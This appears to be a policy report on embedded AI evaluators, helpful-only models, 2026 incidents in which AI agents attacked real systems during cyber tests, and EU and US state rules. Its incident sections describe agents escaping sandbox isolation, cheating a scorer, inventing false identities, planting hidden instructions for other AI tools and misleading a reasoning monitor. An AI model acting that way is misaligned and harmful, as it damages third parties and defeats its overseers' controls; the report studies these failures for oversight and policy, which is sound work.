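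On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development.

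Anthropic was the first to announce detailed terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said that Anthropic had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

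According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic restricts access to architecture details because it worries about leaks, as evaluators may also work for its competitors. It will generally try to share such details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the embedded team's work separate, even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

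Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

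Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also red-team models and test safeguards in a partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings.

Before choosing its evaluators, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a working jailbreak, which attackers could copy, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's own practices.

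On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for each in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it can study | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
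| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, and selected alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, including during training runs | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

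These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

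Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

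OpenAI has given some outside researchers considerable access by earlier standards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo had only a few days for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Goodfire will now analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, though Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like contracting for the company.

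### Do the pledges include unmitigated models?

An evaluator with "employee-like access" may still be unable to use a model without safeguards, because most employees may not be able to use one either. Anthropic uses helpful-only versions of its models in its own assessments of dangerous capabilities, so METR should be able to use them too if its access really is equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This is an inference, and the answer may depend on what METR asks to study.

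At OpenAI, the most likely route to an unmitigated model is through training checkpoints. METR may run its own experiments to elicit misbehaviour in the checkpoints it samples. Late checkpoints may already have had safety training, so whether METR gets an unmitigated model may depend on which checkpoints OpenAI considers relevant. An unreleased model may already have every safeguard and only be awaiting launch.

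Transluce's terms mention raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model, but no helpful-only version. This is not necessarily a flaw, because Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and a helpful-only version could be a misleading guide to how the finished model tends to behave. Apollo needs checkpoints more than a helpful-only version, because it wants to know whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's controls. But leaving out the helpful-only version would be a serious gap in a test of biological or cyber capabilities.

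Evaluators also need enough freedom to report what they find. If Transluce discovers a serious fault in an internal-only model, it can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

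### Researchers without an agreement

An academic with no agreement can test the product once it is on sale. Charnock and colleagues classify this as having no access before deployment. The product's safeguards may hide what the model can do, and rate limits may prevent her from running enough tests for a statistically reliable result.

She may get somewhat further through a developer's paid services. Some let customers fine-tune a model, which can weaken its refusals but not the developer's filters. Charnock and colleagues give GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform as an example. Companies have also sometimes let outside users see token probabilities or adjust how a model chooses its words. Both make measurements more precise but leave the refusals in place.

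Open-weight models give academics much more freedom, but tests on those models cannot show whether a stronger closed model has crossed a danger threshold. Trusted access might help academics whose institutions are among the selected US organisations, but the model would still have its refusal training.

Charnock and colleagues see more promise in structured access, in which researchers run agreed kinds of analysis through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some versions would use secure enclaves, protected computing environments designed to allow analysis of a model without exposing it. These tools are not yet ready for routine use at this scale because they are inefficient for very large computations, and secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

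Even a researcher who gets access for one project may be unable to repeat the work later, because companies replace their models. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outsiders to keep access to the same version after newer ones appear. Helpful-only versions are even harder to check, because the developer may offer them only to a small group of evaluators it chose. An academic who doubts a helpful-only score in a system card usually cannot rerun the test.

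## What has gone wrong when models were tested with fewer safeguards?

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line or a browser. In the cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the testers had switched off some safeguards to find out how much the models could do. These cases are the best evidence so far of what can go wrong in research on models without safeguards, though the missing safeguards were only one of several causes.

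### UK AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising hacking. Agents had to break into the simulated network and retrieve hidden data, a task known as capture the flag. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

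Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and Sol in one of its 35. The other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. Most of the 17 out-of-bounds actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the 17 are not independent pieces of evidence about the model.

That agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It appeared to have mistaken the project for part of its task, according to a diagram from the institute's technical paper reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). Over about 34 hours, it invented people to vouch for the code, sent messages and files to real maintainers, and left hidden instructions for other AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used one of its false identities to support the denial.

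A maintainer refused the code. A wary member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Some agents also found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left publicly accessible.

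Sol's two actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. Sol also made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held material for attacking software on the range, but the set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

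UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. The access was meant to let them download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it describes as common practice in tests of maximum capability. The prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but it gave no rules for using the open internet.

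Some prompts were also faulty. In some runs, the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went beyond its scope.

The institute's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation.

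In August, UK AISI said the evidence was mixed on whether the agent knew that its targets were real, and that it intended to work with METR on an independent review. An independent report on the tests followed on 23 October.

### The incidents at Irregular

The company Irregular builds environments in which AI developers test their models' hacking abilities. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations from Irregular's environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither company knew.

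Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to enter more of the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

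All three models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic states explicitly that they were not helpful-only versions.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs, where it found the incidents. The first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January. Anthropic found that one in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

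Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. In September, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said (Anthropic, 2026).

The new assessment relied partly on resampling, in which researchers edit the evidence a model sees and restart it from a chosen point in a transcript. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they saw single results from the run without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that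 the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Resampling also made the internal research model's decision to stop less reassuring, because the model carried on attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed the attack was allowed. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This suggests that clear limits in the prompt would have helped with at least one of the three models.

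On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that the same thing had happened with OpenAI's models. They had also been told they had no internet access, and one broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta then disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and the model had exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

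In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular says that the problem was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remain open. But the firm would not tell a reporter whether other clients were affected (The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the firm's post-mortem did not give the total number of incidents.

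### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known kind of software flaw into a working attack. Their sandbox had no open internet connection at the start, but it let them fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

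A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had removed more safeguards than UK AISI or Anthropic. The models ran without production classifiers, without the system prompts that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. They also had "reduced cyber refusals", according to OpenAI's first announcement, as quoted by ITPro. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had also disabled monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox.

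The detail about monitoring comes from that one secondary account, so it is less certain than the rest.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, agents in training runs used Artifactory to leave notes for one another and then to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline and fixed several weaknesses. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

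Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised a new alert on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied the agents' behaviour independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. METR estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack, and concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions.

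OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It found cases where a model earned a reward after breaking into off-limits parts of its environment, and this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Unsolvable tasks made the behaviour worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

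### How much did the missing safeguards matter?

| Tests | Safeguards off | Internet access intended? | What the models were told | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | Cyber classifiers | Yes | Which networks were in scope, and some that were not; no rules for using the internet | UK AISI's security team, up to three days after the behaviour began |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular, January to July | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | No, misconfiguration | That they were in a simulation without internet access | Anthropic, from old transcripts: up to about three months later for the first three incidents, seven for the fourth |
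| OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular | Some of OpenAI's usual safeguards | No, misconfiguration | OpenAI's models: that they had no internet access | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July | Classifiers, product system prompts, action review and some refusals | No, the agents got around the controls | To build working attacks on software flaws | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, 12 days after they got online |

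None of these tests has a matching run with the classifiers on, so we cannot tell from the table how much difference the classifiers would have made. The models in the UK AISI incidents and the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed still had refusal and alignment training, so that training did not prevent those incidents. UK AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to leave outsiders alone.

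Both developers have since estimated what their products' safeguards would have done. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. A separate classifier for dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning treated the environment as simulated and led the monitor to do the same.

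OpenAI similarly found that its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But the testers had set hacking as the task, so a classifier that blocks hacking would probably have ended the exercise long before any agent reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have learned little about what the model could do. The developers' estimates are good evidence that ordinary customers have more protection, but they don't show that testers could have kept the classifiers on.

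OpenAI also ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product, Codex, in place of the simpler prompts it uses for research. Preliminary results showed that this could reduce the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. The experiment does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software, but it suggests that testers can turn off the classifiers while keeping a safeguard that helps the model stay within the task.

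Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Willison was surprised that UK AISI had no network sandboxing, but not that agents with open access and no classifiers attacked real targets. At OpenAI, however, the agents broke through the isolation. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. This fits UK AISI and Irregular better than OpenAI, where monitoring raised an alert in June and the failure was the decision to let the run continue.

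Experts also disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and warned that talk of rogue AI obscures the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. Mitchell's account explains why the agents attacked something, but it explains less well why Mythos 5 kept going as signs accumulated that its targets were real, or why it acted against real people in some runs where UK AISI had given it a workable task.

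Classifiers would probably have stopped most of these attacks, but the testers had a good reason to remove them. They had no comparable reason to leave a network open and unmonitored, to omit limits on its use or to set impossible tasks. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their controls.

The Hugging Face case also supports starting controls before public release. A rule that applied only at release would never have covered the research model, since OpenAI did not plan to release it. But agents had already reached the internet during training runs in May, so even safeguards that began at the end of training would have come too late for those runs.

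### Later simulations

Testers have since studied similar behaviour in simulations, where an agent can attack a realistic target without harming anyone. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on, were unrequested and hit targets that were out of scope.

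By contrast, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both results may be right, because a model can behave better in ordinary coding work and worse when its task is to attack something. Even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

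The institute's figures also mix willingness to attack with skill, because they count completed attacks. If, hypothetically, both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by succeeding in 73% of its attempts, and Sol would reach 6.3% by succeeding in about 16%. The gap could therefore come entirely from Astra's greater skill, but it could also come from a greater willingness to attack.

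Anthropic built its own simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. It gave models a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The result may be weak evidence of what they would do if they thought a target was real.

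The figures of 29.2% for Astra and about 30% for Mythos 5.1 measure different things, so they don't show that the two models are equally dangerous. UK AISI counted completed supply-chain attacks, while Anthropic counted severely harmful actions in a task that left the model no legitimate way to succeed. The scenarios, instructions and surrounding software also differed. Each pair of figures compares an older and a newer model from one company under one set of conditions. To compare models across companies, the same tester would need to run both on the same tasks.

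Neither simulation's results can be compared with UK AISI's July rate either, because many of the July tasks had a permitted solution. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of the July runs and did severe harm in about four-fifths of Anthropic's simulated runs.

### Misuse, theft and leaks

Unmitigated models also create risks even when agents follow their instructions. An employee or outside evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, which would be harder to detect than the July incidents. UK AISI noticed unusual network traffic, but reading an answer on a screen doesn't create any. The transcript might not reveal the misuse either, because testers ask dangerous questions as part of their job.

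The published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe legitimate tests that went wrong, not people who abused their access. This is only weak evidence that such abuse is rare. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts for attacks on real systems missed one, and such a search would not necessarily find a person who misused a model in conversation.

Someone who stole a helpful-only model would not need to remove its refusals. The accounts of these incidents describe stolen credentials and data, not stolen weights. But a model under test can weaken the security around it, as happened at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and obtained access tokens for the service that manages its secrets. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. A human intruder might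 have been able to use them too.

Leaks are better documented, though the known cases did not involve evaluators' findings. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent copied a private archive of cybersecurity test material, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public dataset. In March 2026, a misconfigured system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public, according to *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026). Five days later, a routine update accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

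A leaked list of working jailbreaks would be more useful to an attacker than most company files, at least until the developer fixed the weaknesses. A thief could also use results from a helpful-only model to decide which model is worth stealing. The danger grows when several developers rely on the same tester. Irregular worked with at least three competing companies, and a single kind of misconfiguration there affected models from all of them. A leak at such a firm could likewise expose weaknesses in several companies' models.

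## What do laws, codes and company frameworks require?

A voluntary European code has the most detailed rules on models without safeguards, including that evaluators should have access to them. California and New York require developers to manage the risks of internal use, but have no separate rules for versions without safeguards. Company frameworks set the level of protection a model needs, but mostly do not specify which versions must have it.

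### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show that they comply by signing the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

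The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among these powers. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

For risk assessment, the glossary in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* generally defines a "model" as all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations". A developer that has trained a helpful-only version must therefore assess that version's risks as well as those of the version it sells, and may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

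Signatories to the Code commit to "appropriate" safety mitigations throughout the model's life, taking into account how they plan to release it, so not every version needs every safeguard. Limiting access to vetted users counts as one such mitigation. The security requirements are stricter, and the developer must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless the weights of a more capable model are already public. The measures include a register of every device that holds a copy, encryption, sandboxes and limits on who can reach the model directly. Developers can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

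### What evaluators should get

Under Appendix 3.4 of the chapter, teams that evaluate a model before release should have adequate access to it, including, as appropriate, its activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They should also have enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days, and engineering help to find refusals that would artificially lower the scores. Because deeper access can put the model's security at risk, the developer must take matching security measures.

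"As appropriate" leaves much to the developer's judgement, and "if it exists" means that a developer without a helpful-only version need not make one for this purpose. But Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk of underestimating a model and to match what the relevant attackers could get out of it, and it lists fine-tuning as one method. If those attackers could remove the model's refusals through training, a developer would find it hard to match them without doing the same.

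The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. This is close to the pairing of results that Bowen and colleagues recommended, although the public may see only a summary of the report.

Appendix 3.5 also requires developers to use independent external evaluators and to give them the same kind of access, information and time. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk, and have no known differences likely to make it materially more dangerous. The second is for a developer that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days,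 but could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

Measure 3.5, a less familiar provision, applies after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, though it can set stricter criteria and security for the less protected version. It cannot normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing.

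If developers applied this generously, it would be a large improvement for academics who want to check a helpful-only model's score in a system card. But the Code does not define an adequate number of evaluators or give any particular evaluator a right to access. Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 without pre-release testing by UK AISI would not by itself breach the Code if other qualified evaluators had tested the model.

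### Models that never leave the company

It is less clear how far the European rules cover a model that its developer keeps to itself. Kwon and Casper note that the AI Act covers AI *systems* put into service for the provider's "own use", but mentions general-purpose *models* only in connection with placing them on the market. Recital 97 partly addresses this, because a provider that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A model used in an internal coding agent would probably be covered. A helpful-only model that is only run on test questions might not be, unless it is a version of a model that the company also sells.

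The Act also contains something close to a research exemption in Article 2(6), which excludes AI systems that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper understand this to cover interpretability work and model organisms for safety research, but not using AI to develop commercial models faster. The deliberately faulty models in *AuditBench* would easily qualify. A helpful-only version of a commercial model is a harder case, since the developer might use it only for research but needs the results to decide whether to launch a product.

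Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or enters service. Both provisions put activities entirely outside the Act, without setting conditions on who may use an unmitigated model or how. A research exemption from an end-of-training rule would need to set those conditions.

The Commission also learns much less about a model that stays in-house. Companies must submit a detailed Model Report only when they put the model on the market. Kwon and Casper note that for an internal model, the Commission mainly sees the company's high-level safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so the company might never have had to submit a Model Report for it.

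### California and New York

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the office keeps confidential.

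Although these provisions do not mention helpful-only models or other versions without safeguards, they cover them, because the compute threshold counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning. A helpful-only version of a frontier model is therefore also a frontier model.

SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give an outside evaluator access to a helpful-only version without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires. This access isn't obviously "internal use" either, so the quarterly summaries may leave it out. The developer's general framework would still apply, since the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

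The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, has no such exclusion in the wording that Kwon and Casper quote. It defines deployment as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Read literally, that could make lending a model to an evaluator count as deployment, while leaving a company's own use of the same model outside the ban on non-compliant deployment.

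As amended, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments add a requirement, also in California's law, for summaries of internal-use risk every three months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

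Kwon and Casper note that New York requires developers to register and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California has no register and allows 15 days. New York's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the state's law, so it could specify how the law applies to unmitigated models without a new statute.

Under these provisions of both laws, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and state in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved. The provisions don't require outside audits, so a developer could comply by reporting that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

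| | EU Code of Practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Law | Law, amended version in effect from January 2027 |
| Internal use | Risk management throughout the model's life; detailed report only when the model goes on the market | Published framework; confidential summaries, normally every three months | As in California |
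| Outside testing | Required before release, with two exceptions | Developer describes any use of third parties | As in California |
| Versions without safeguards | Part of the "model"; evaluators get access as appropriate | No separate rule | No separate rule |

The state laws also make an exception for some incidents during tests. In California, a critical safety incident means death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the same exclusion for New York. Without it, developers might have to report deception that they elicited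 on purpose.

Under these definitions, the break-ins from Irregular's test environments would probably not have been reportable in California. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for deception tests might not have applied, but it is unclear whether getting around a network restriction counts as deceiving the developer. The European Code is stricter here and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

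### Gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper studied the European rules, the two state laws and the congressional bill in January 2026, before New York's governor signed the amendments. The first of the three gaps they found is in scope, because neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. A helpful-only model that five testers use for a week might not reach that threshold, while one that hundreds of researchers use every day probably would.

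They also found that the rules assume a stable product, which an internal model may not be. Both state laws let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and the European Code relies on the developer to judge when its earlier safety argument no longer holds. A company might retrain a model many times between reports without treating any one change as significant. Removing a model's refusals takes little training, so a rule that measured change by the amount of retraining could miss it.

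The remaining gap is regulators' lack of information. They receive summaries written by the companies and have no independent way to check them. They also cannot ask about an internal model they don't know exists.

Kwon and Casper discuss one remedy, basing obligations on how a company uses a system, including whether it operates with reduced safeguards. This would cover helpful-only models without banning them. They also argue that internal use of a comparable system should trigger the same security and safety requirements as external use. A law that copied that sentence would come close to requiring refusals in every internal version. Kwon and Casper probably do not intend this, because they also warn against burdening legitimate research.

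Delaney and colleagues offer companies a more practical guide, which aims to satisfy all three sets of rules and in places goes beyond them. Under the guide, a developer argues that its internal model is safe by examining whether the model itself or a malicious employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. If a change seriously undermines the argument, the developer sends the regulator a full update within 14 days.

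The guide asks how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safety filters, which is one of the largest gaps in the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute. It also asks whether the company logs all interactions and looks for unusual patterns of use. Delaney and colleagues would put this information in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use it to plan how to evade the controls.

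The guide lists, as evidence about insiders' means, whether models reliably refuse harmful instructions even from authorised staff. A helpful-only model fails this test by design, so if it is also more capable than any model the public can use, the developer has to argue from insiders' motive and opportunity instead. Anthropic acknowledges in its February 2026 risk report, which the guide quotes, that its ASL-3 protections are not meant to defend against sophisticated insiders.

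### The companies' own frameworks

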